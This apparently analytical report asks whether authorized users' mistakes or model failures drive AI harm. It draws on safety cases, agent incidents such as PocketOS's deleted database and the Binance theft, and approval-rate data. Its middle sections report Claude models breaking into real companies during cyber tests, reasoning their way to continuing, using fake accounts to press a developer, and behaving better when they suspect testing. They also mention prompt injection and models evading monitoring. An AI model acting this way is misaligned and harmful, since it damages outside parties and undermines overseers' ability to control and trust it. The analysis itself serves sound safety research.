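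Barrett and colleagues distinguish the risk stated in a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. For example, a forecaster whose predictions of all-day sun are wrong 1 time in 20 can be 95 percent confident in such a forecast. The overall risk depends on both numbers. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 and deserves 95 percent confidence. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 6 in 100,000, mostly because the argument might be wrong. This is the residual formula again, with *A* standing for everything the argument takes for granted.

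Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be right. To have 95 percent confidence in the whole piece, they needed 99.3 percent in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 50 such parts, they would need 99.9 percent in each. They note that independent arguments for the same claim could ease the requirement. They estimated the probabilities using language models instead of a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this procedure, but that doesn't make the estimates accurate.

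Published safety cases are often vague about users. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but couldn't tell whether it covered harm from mistakes or from people misusing the model while it schemed. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company had not published an analysis of the failures that would remain.

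In one step of its argument, DeepMind assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little evidence for this assumption and offered two counterexamples, both of which began with mistakes by people who had legitimate access and required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the assumption.

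Proofs play a small part in safety cases for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, with others such as tests, expert judgment and data from use. According to the paper, safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants can build on detailed specifications, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. Developers often argue only that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which is little guide to the absolute risk if nobody measured how risky the old way was. A supplier may also update a model without telling the organizations that use it, so an assumption that was true when a hospital wrote its safety case can become false even if the hospital changes nothing.

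Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI developers for treating safety cases mainly as a justification for release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. A hospital that followed this practice would record how often it expects its pharmacists to miss a dangerous order, and measure the rate again whenever the AI model changed.

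## How authorized users of AI systems go wrong

The hospital's administrator, its pharmacists and the engineers who wrote its software all have legitimate access to the AI system, but premise 4's comparison with pilots covers only some of them. The distinction matters more now that many AI systems are *agents*, which run commands, move files or place orders as well as answering questions. An agent can do damage with a user's permissions while the user is busy elsewhere.

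### Who counts as an authorized user

| Role | Relation to the AI system | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | Has access from the system's owner and uses the system as it stands | A pharmacist approving orders |
| Outside attacker | Has no access, or got it by theft or deception | A thief with a stolen login |
| Developer | Builds, trains or changes the system | The engineer who wrote the gate |
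| Insider | Has access through a job and abuses it on purpose | A pharmacist ordering opioids to sell |
| AI agent | Acts with permissions that people gave it | The ordering system |

An insider is a kind of authorized user, because their access is genuine even though their purpose is wrong. An AI agent is not an authorized user, because the definition covers only people. Roles depend on what someone is doing at the time, so an engineer is a developer while training a model and an authorized user when asking it to tidy some files.

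Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent obeys a sentence hidden in one supplier's web page that tells any AI agent to buy from that supplier. This is a *prompt injection*, carried out by an outside attacker who doesn't need a login. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which planted text makes an agent send a user's private data to a third party. It lists the malicious page and the developer's poor filtering of the agent's input as contributing factors, and neither is a mistake by the user. The pharmacist would share the blame only for a further mistake, such as giving a price-comparison agent the power to buy.

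Something similar happened in 2025, when someone planted a malicious instruction in Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, blamed an access token in the project that had the wrong scope. The assistant's developers had made that mistake, and the programmers who installed the assistant had done nothing wrong.

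Evaluators are unusual among authorized users of AI models because they set the conditions in which a model will act, much as a maintenance crew determines the condition of an aircraft. An evaluator who accidentally leaves a network connection open when setting up a test makes a latent error, whereas pilots usually make active ones.

A person who intends harm can also be an authorized user, at least where a provider opens accounts to anyone who accepts its terms, but the harm they intend isn't a mistake. Boeing excludes sabotage and hijacking from its accident statistics, so a comparison of AI users with pilots should also exclude deliberate misuse, or else include it for both groups.

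Finally, one agent may give authority to another. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent passes its login to a second agent, which then orders the wrong drug. The sensible rule is to trace the permissions back to a person, in this case the pharmacist who authorized the first agent. But the pharmacist made no decision about the second agent. If the software offered no way to stop an agent from passing on its powers, the error belongs to the developers.

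### Six kinds of error

Authorized users can go wrong in at least six ways, and each has a documented example from 2025 or 2026:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete instruction | Anthropic's test prompts did not tell its models which systems they could attack |
| Excessive permissions | A coding agent at the start-up PocketOS had the power to delete live data |
| Approval without reading | Programmers switched off their agents' approval prompts and then lost files |
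| Acting on a wrong answer | Anthropic relied on an AI search that missed one of four security incidents |
| Misconfiguration | Engineers at Amazon used an AI agent with the wrong access settings |
| Deliberate misuse | Account holders used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage |

The categories overlap. Permissions are excessive when someone knowingly grants more than the task needs, while a misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what its owner intended. The two can look the same from outside. Most of the examples also had a cause other than a user's mistake.

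In July 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search its records for tests in which Claude had wrongly reached the internet, and it announced three incidents. In September it explained that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. Anthropic had relied on the search because there were so many records and it wanted to publish quickly. People act on unchecked answers even when they distrust the source. TechTarget reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project.

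The espionage case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic's safeguards against misuse did not prevent the campaign, though the company later detected it. User training would not have helped, because these users acted deliberately.

### Deleted databases and an Amazon outage

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the loss caused a 30-hour outage.

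Accounts of this incident differ mainly over whom or what to blame. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, also blames Railway, his company's cloud host, and an industry that advertises safety faster than it provides it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model. Railway let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume, and issued access tokens broad enough for an agent working in a test environment to reach live data. The press article stored in the AI Incident Database (2026)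 treats the case as a user's error of over-reliance on AI, though it adds that the incident ended well with Railway's help.

The cause given in each account was probably necessary for the loss. As the customer, Crane has an interest in blaming the suppliers, but that doesn't change the facts about the backups. A company that stores its only backups beside the original data can lose both to a tired employee as easily as to an agent.

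Better instructions don't always help. TechTarget reported that an agent made by the software company Replit "went awry" for an early adopter in July 2025. The user, investor Jason Lemkin, said it had deleted a live database even though he had told it to change nothing.

The basic facts of the Amazon outage are in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service two months earlier. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them as saying that the engineers let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

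Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. Amazon called the report of a second outage entirely false. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

Amazon argued that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with a manual action. That is true of the access settings, but if the Financial Times is right about the deletion, a human engineer with the same access would probably have looked for a less destructive repair. Narrower access, an engineer watching the agent or an agent that asked before deleting things might each have prevented the outage. By naming only the access settings, Amazon attributed the outage entirely to its staff, although the agent,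 which it sells to customers, may also have been a cause. Amazon's later safeguards included compulsory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which also suggests that the settings were not the whole problem.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the exchange's own AI tools to get deeper into its network. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exchange traced the start of the attack to June, when an engineer unknowingly downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the thieves had already learned who worked on what. In September they used a fake recruitment process to trick another engineer, who was looking for a new job.

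Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that on 20 October the thieves used the engineer's computer to reach the internal AI tool, and through it the computers of two more employees. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty several of Binance's wallets. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about 2.85 billion dollars. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

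The thieves were clearly outside attackers, but the AI tool presumably received their requests from an authorized user's computer, so they may have appeared in its log as that user. The hospital's proof about its gate had to assume that nobody had stolen a pharmacist's login, and a similar assumption failed here. The two deceived engineers made ordinary mistakes that people made long before AI, such as running a program from a stranger. The AI-related mistake was probably giving the tool too much access. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls.

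Ori Segal, who runs a security company, made a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal saw the victim's use of AI as the new element and said none of the other steps needed a model. Segal also described an organizational obstacle to reporting. An employee who suspects that a job interview was a trap must admit to job hunting to report it, so companies should promise in advance not to punish such reports. Segal did not know whether this obstacle had delayed anything at Binance.

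### Anthropic's cyber tests

The fullest account of an AI incident with two kinds of cause is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. The paper describes what it found in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

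The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. They did not say which systems were part of the exercise. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet connection was open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. With the incident that Anthropic found in August, there were four:

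| Model | Runs | What it did | When it met signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real and went on |
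| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Argued that it was still in a simulation and went on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything.

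In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In other words, people had set up the test wrongly, and the models had behaved fairly reasonably given what they had been told. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped by itself.

In September it withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had reread the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activity and rerun the tests from chosen points with the evidence changed. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the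 researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model that had stopped in the original run kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow task and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning. It named the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' misaligned conduct as a second failure that the error had exposed. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

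Most or all of these incidents seem to belong to *b* in the accident formula, the accidents that need both a mistake and a fault. Without the open connection, no model could have reached a real company, and a model that stopped at the first good evidence would have done little or no harm. An analyst who had to choose one primary cause could have attributed the same events to people in July and to the machine in September. As with Chernobyl, deeper investigation moved some of the blame from the people who ran the test to the design of what they were testing.

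Human decisions also shaped the model's behavior. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. Developers made that mistake, while evaluators and a contractor were responsible for the open connection. The incomplete instructions may have mattered as much as either, since Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

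Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not involve the configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorized actions. Fixing every misconfiguration would therefore not prevent all incidents of this kind. Better models would help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave on a real network.

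### How often users approve and interrupt agents

Incidents show that users sometimes fail to supervise agents, but not how often. The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's data, reports that users approved 97 percent of prompts for single commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent.

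These figures don't show how carefully people read the prompts. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, a user who refuses 3 in 100 might be refusing every harmful command or none of them. The field data don't record which commands were harmful, but in an experiment the researchers can know this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 133 of 199 requests (67 percent) for actions that went beyond the task. Participants may be more careless than people at work because they have less to lose, but the result gives little reason to assume that the 3 percent of commands refused in the field include the harmful ones.

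Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes users gradually letting the agent act without asking as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20 percent of them, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners, according to the summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. Perhaps they stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This could be as safe as approving each action, or safer, if they notice the trouble before the agent does something irreversible, which at PocketOS would have meant within nine seconds.

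Anthropic interprets the shift mainly as growing trust, but says some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. James Reason made the same point about unsafe acts in industry. The 750-session group will also exclude people who rarely use agents or gave up on them early, so part of the difference may come from which users remain.

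*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review played a part in 105, or 36 percent. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. At least six reports involved both. A user who approves a command without any way of seeing its effect has hardly made an error, and a clearer prompt from the developer might have prevented the approval.

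Reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't replace reviewing its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent can install a program or read a private file and leave no trace of it in the code it delivers. It adds that little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also look closely at what it asks to do. Refusing a permission request may not stop the agent either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. That is useful if the user objected only to one file, but not if the user objected to the goal itself.

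### What the incident databases can count

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) give their sizes:

| Collection | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | April 2026 |
| AIAAIC | 2,249 incidents and controversies | June 2026 |
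| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | April 2026 |

The OECD's incident count was more than six times that of the AI Incident Database. The two counts use different definitions and collection methods, so the gap need not mean that either is wrong. Both probably miss far more harm than they record.

None of the collections gives a share of incidents attributed to human error comparable to the figures for aviation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some classification schemes record why an incident happened and others only what harm it did. It is also unsettled whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports that fields for causes and for the system's autonomy are optional in the AI Incident Database, and that AIAAIC has no explicit field for the mechanism of failure.

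Researchers who sort incidents by cause have mostly determined the share attributed to people by choosing which cases to include. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* narrowed 3,754 records from two collections to 695, keeping only cases in which the agent caused an actual failure or harm and the failure arose between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Because every incident involves both an agent and a person, the set can show how the two go wrong together but not how often either is to blame. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 failures of working AI systems by the component in which they began, such as the part that retrieves documents (38 incidents) or the part that writes the answer (31). A user's mistake could appear in this classification only as a fault in some component. The choice of cases raised the human share in the NRC's review of nuclear events,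 but here it would push the share towards zero.

The collections also lack a count of uses, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Anthropic's investigation is a rare exception, but its rate depends on what one counts. Its first search found six runs with incidents among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later, wider search covered 481 million records and confirmed seven runs in all, or one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower only because the search covered more records, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

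The accounts of the largest incidents also come mostly from the organizations involved. Amazon and Binance each published the results of their own investigations, and PocketOS's story comes largely from its founder. Anthropic has published evidence against its own models and has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. An earlier assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's view of its models using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, though it did neither. An airline has no such right over a report by the NTSB.

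## Whether AI users resemble pilots and plant operators

The incident databases contain no rate for AI users' mistakes, so premise 4 relies on an analogy between those users and pilots or control-room workers. The two groups differ in many ways, and a difference matters here if it raises or lowers the *user residual*, the harm that authorized users' mistakes still cause when the other protections work.

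| | Pilots and plant operators | AI users | Effect on the user residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Long, with examinations and licences | Usually none | Larger |
| Number of people | Hundreds of thousands of airline pilots | More than a billion | Larger |
| Task | Defined, with written procedures | Almost anything | Larger |
| Time to react | Seconds or minutes in an emergency | Often unlimited, but seconds once an agent is acting | Smaller for advice, larger for agents |
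| Harm per mistake | Up to hundreds of deaths | Usually trivial | Smaller |
| Intent to harm | Very rare | A small fraction of a huge number | Larger, if misuse counts |
| Independence | Mostly separate mistakes | Millions of people rely on one model | Same average, worse extremes |

In the United States a new airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying, and the NRC examines and licenses every reactor operator. The hospital's pharmacists hold licences too, but no examiner has tested whether they can spot the kinds of mistake an AI model makes. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a contract have no relevant licence. They also have no procedure to follow, which makes their mistakes more likely and harder to count. An investigator can compare a pilot's actions with a checklist, but can detect a bad request for a letter only if the letter causes trouble.

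OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose each of them made one request a week that could go wrong, and these requests went wrong at the rate airline flights have accidents, 1.32 per million. Users would then have about 82,000 accidents a year, compared with 51 for the airlines in 2025. If about 1 in 200 of these accidents killed someone, the yearly deaths would match the airlines'. Users surely make mistakes far more often than once in a million requests, but most of those mistakes waste only a few minutes. The total harm therefore depends heavily on the few people who use AI for drug orders, power grids or live databases, and little can be learned about them from a count of all users.

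Airlines choose their pilots, whereas many AI providers let anyone open an account. If 1 user in 100,000 wanted to do serious harm, OpenAI alone would have 12,000 such users. Premise 4 concerns mistakes, so users who intend harm belong in a separate category.

People who use the same AI model can all make the same mistake at once. If 10,000 pharmacists at different hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a bad order in a given week, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 bad orders get through, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16. If they all use one AI model, and once in 1,000 weeks it recommends the same wrong dose so convincingly that everyone approves it, the average is still 10 a week, but 999 weeks have none and one has 10,000. Hospitals that could treat ten poisoned patients a week could not treat thousands at once. Aircraft of one type also share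 a design, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed, but regulators could ground that fleet. One advantage of a shared model is that a single correction reaches all of its users, while airlines have to retrain pilots a few at a time.

### Models that still fail

The table leaves out the biggest difference. The argument from aviation is based on a period when aircraft were already dependable, and AI models are not yet that dependable.

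Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their own review as relatively lightweight.

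Airliners are considered safe because they hardly ever fail in ways that could kill everyone on board, whereas the July models were considered low-risk mainly because a failure could do only limited damage. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities in October 2025, when it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

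Recent models fail often in tests under difficult conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking it builds into its generally released models, so the figure overstates what an ordinary customer would see.

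Newer models do better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether earlier improvements reflected better training or greater awareness of being tested.

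These percentages come from scenarios that testers design to provoke failures, so they are not accident rates. Anthropic's widest search of its own records confirmed only about one break-in for every 69 million runs. Still, 3 percent in a hard test is much worse than the record of a mature machine, and nobody yet has a reliable way to convert test failure rates into accident rates.

Pilots took 57 percent of the direct blame for American airline accidents in 1934–38, when engines still failed quite often. A defender of premise 4 could fairly argue from this that unreliable machines don't necessarily dominate the accident record. But a 1930s engine could only stop or catch fire. An AI agent can misjudge a situation even when its user gave a sound instruction, and investigators in the 1930s would have listed that kind of error under pilots.

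### When the AI does the operating

An AI agent is more like a pilot than its user is, because the agent works the controls in real time and makes the active errors. The user is more like the dispatchers of the 1930s, who cleared flights to leave, had little to do with them afterwards and escaped direct blame for the accidents.

This change has gone furthest at the AI companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this and several other items were ordinary business.

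If agents do the operating, people still choose goals, grant access and maintain the systems. Suppose a hospital manager tells the ordering system to cut the cost of unused stock by a third, and it stops buying a rarely needed antidote. No pharmacist has wrongly approved an order, because the system never submitted one. Maintenance failures can also go unnoticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models.

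Mistakes in setting up agents are latent errors, which outnumbered active errors by more than four to one in the American nuclear events. As agents take over more work, the remaining people resemble pilots less and an airline's managers and mechanics more. These professionals are fewer than ordinary users and easier to train, but one of their mistakes, such as a bad access setting, can affect everything an agent does until somebody notices it, whereas a bad approval affects only one order.

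Ordinary users still have a role, though, because anyone who gives an agent a task and a password has set a goal and granted access. Over a billion people could end up doing a manager's job, most without the training that even a poor manager gets.

### Three views of where the risk lies

Whether users will dominate also depends on what sort of thing safety is, and researchers disagree about that.

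Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organizations, incentives and machines. Their evidence comes from past disasters in which parts that each worked as intended combined to cause harm. One of their AI examples is a program that decided which patients needed extra care, using the cost of their treatment to measure how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. One could have proved that the program calculated costs correctly, and the clinicians who relied on it need not have made any mistakes.

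On this view, if a large share of AI failures were attributed to users, that would partly reflect how blame is assigned. Kroll and colleagues borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends an unsuitable drug, and a nurse is blamed for not catching the mistake because the hospital made the nurse the "human in the loop". Elish made a similar argument about the crash of Air France 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the terms of its certification, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

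Kroll and colleagues accept that better components help and that formal verification can close the gap between a specification and the real software, but they object to treating either as enough. Their history is sometimes too generous to operators. They write that investigators of Chernobyl found no operator deviation from procedure, but even in its revised account, the IAEA found that some of the operators' actions were badly judged. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" because they think risk arises when components interact in a particular setting. That makes it hard for them to say much about a model that would behave dangerously in many settings.

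Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, reach a related conclusion with a narrower argument. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that is not available to the model. For example, the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or for fraud, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. They argue that refusals would block honest users and barely slow down criminals, so most defences against misuse belong elsewhere, such as in the filters that scan incoming email. This view fits premise 4 best, because it treats what people do with a model as central, but it does not imply that users' honest mistakes are the main danger.

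Their argument is strong for misuse and weaker for agents. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5 crossed the boundary far more often than Mythos 5.2 did. Unless Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it was being tested, much of that difference must come from the models. The test environment matters too, since a properly closed network would have kept either model away from real companies.

People who see misaligned models as the main risk think the worst harm could come from a capable model pursuing aims that nobody gave it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that after the incidents of 2026, a number of researchers and industry leaders came to think the risk of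 losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down. If they are right, we can predict little about the future from the figures for users' mistakes so far, because the largest risk has not yet caused any accidents to count.

The same feature makes the view hard to test. Cotra writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the benchmarks. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade its monitoring. Much of the rest of the argument relies on this claim, because finding no sign of hidden misalignment is reassuring only if a model could not have hidden it. The company lists as one limitation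 that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to handle a million drug orders a year. Count the harm from one ordinary bad order as one unit. The model writes 200 dangerous orders a year and the pharmacists miss 1 in 20, so model failure causes 10 units of harm. The pharmacists give 60 wrong instructions of their own, and the model catches nine in ten of them, which leaves 6 units from user error. One employee a year manages to steal drugs through the system, doing 5 units of harm. Each row below changes the starting assumptions as described:

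| Assumptions | Model failure | User error | Misuse | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 5 | Model failure, 48% |
| Model writes 20 times fewer dangerous orders, and pharmacists miss 41% of them | 4.1 | 6 | 5 | User error, 40% |
| The same, and the model catches 99% of wrong instructions | 4.1 | 0.6 | 5 | Misuse, 52% |
| Each theft does 50 units of harm | 10 | 6 | 50 | Misuse, 76% |
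| Once in ten years, a faulty update causes 500 bad orders | 60 | 6 | 5 | Model failure, 85% |
| Missed model errors count against the pharmacists | 0 | 16 | 5 | User error, 76% |

The second row shows what to expect if the argument from aviation is right. Its 41 percent comes from Skitka's experiment. If pharmacists became that inattentive, user error would overtake model failure only when the model wrote fewer than 15 dangerous orders a year instead of 200.

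As the third row shows, the argument assumes that a better model would improve at its own work without getting much better at catching other people's mistakes. This assumption is rarely stated, and it seems unlikely to hold for a system that can read the patient's notes and ask whether the pharmacist really meant 100 tablets. Cockpit displays may have helped pilots in a similar way.

The last row changes only who gets the blame. Model failure is either the largest category or absent from the same 21 units of harm, depending on whether a missed error counts against the model that made it or the person who let it through. Kroll and colleagues would probably reject both versions. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that such probabilities are unknowable, and prefer to identify the dangerous states a system can get into and redesign it so that it can't reach them.

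People who fear misaligned models would add a figure to the first column that no hospital could estimate from its records. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million units of harm would add 100, more than everything else in any row. Within a few months, the hospitals could measure how many bad orders their pharmacists miss and how many wrong instructions they give. They would need much longer to get good estimates of the figures that change the table most, because thefts happen once a year and bad updates once a decade.

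## Engineered limits on what users can do

The hospitals in the invented comparison could try to make their pharmacists and their model err less often, and they could also limit the damage a mistake does. A cap on order size works equally well whether the pharmacist is alert or exhausted. Limits like this are the main exception to Premise 3, that component proofs don't cover the human causes of accidents, because engineers can prove what a limit does without knowing anything about the person.

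### Aircraft that refuse a command

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers apply a set of rules called *flight-envelope protection*, which limits the pilot to the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely. One rule stops the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the wing, and another keeps a violent pull on the controls from loading the wings beyond their strength. The rules don't restrict the pilot within that range, so a pilot can still fly a working aircraft into a mountain.

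The Airbus A320 brought this protection into wide use from 1988. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, sorts jets into generations by their cockpit technology. These are its ten-year average rates of fatal accidents per million flights:

| Generation | What was new | Loss of control in flight | Flying into terrain | All fatal accidents |
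|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (from 1964) | Better autopilots | 0.34 | At least 0.30 | 1.11 |
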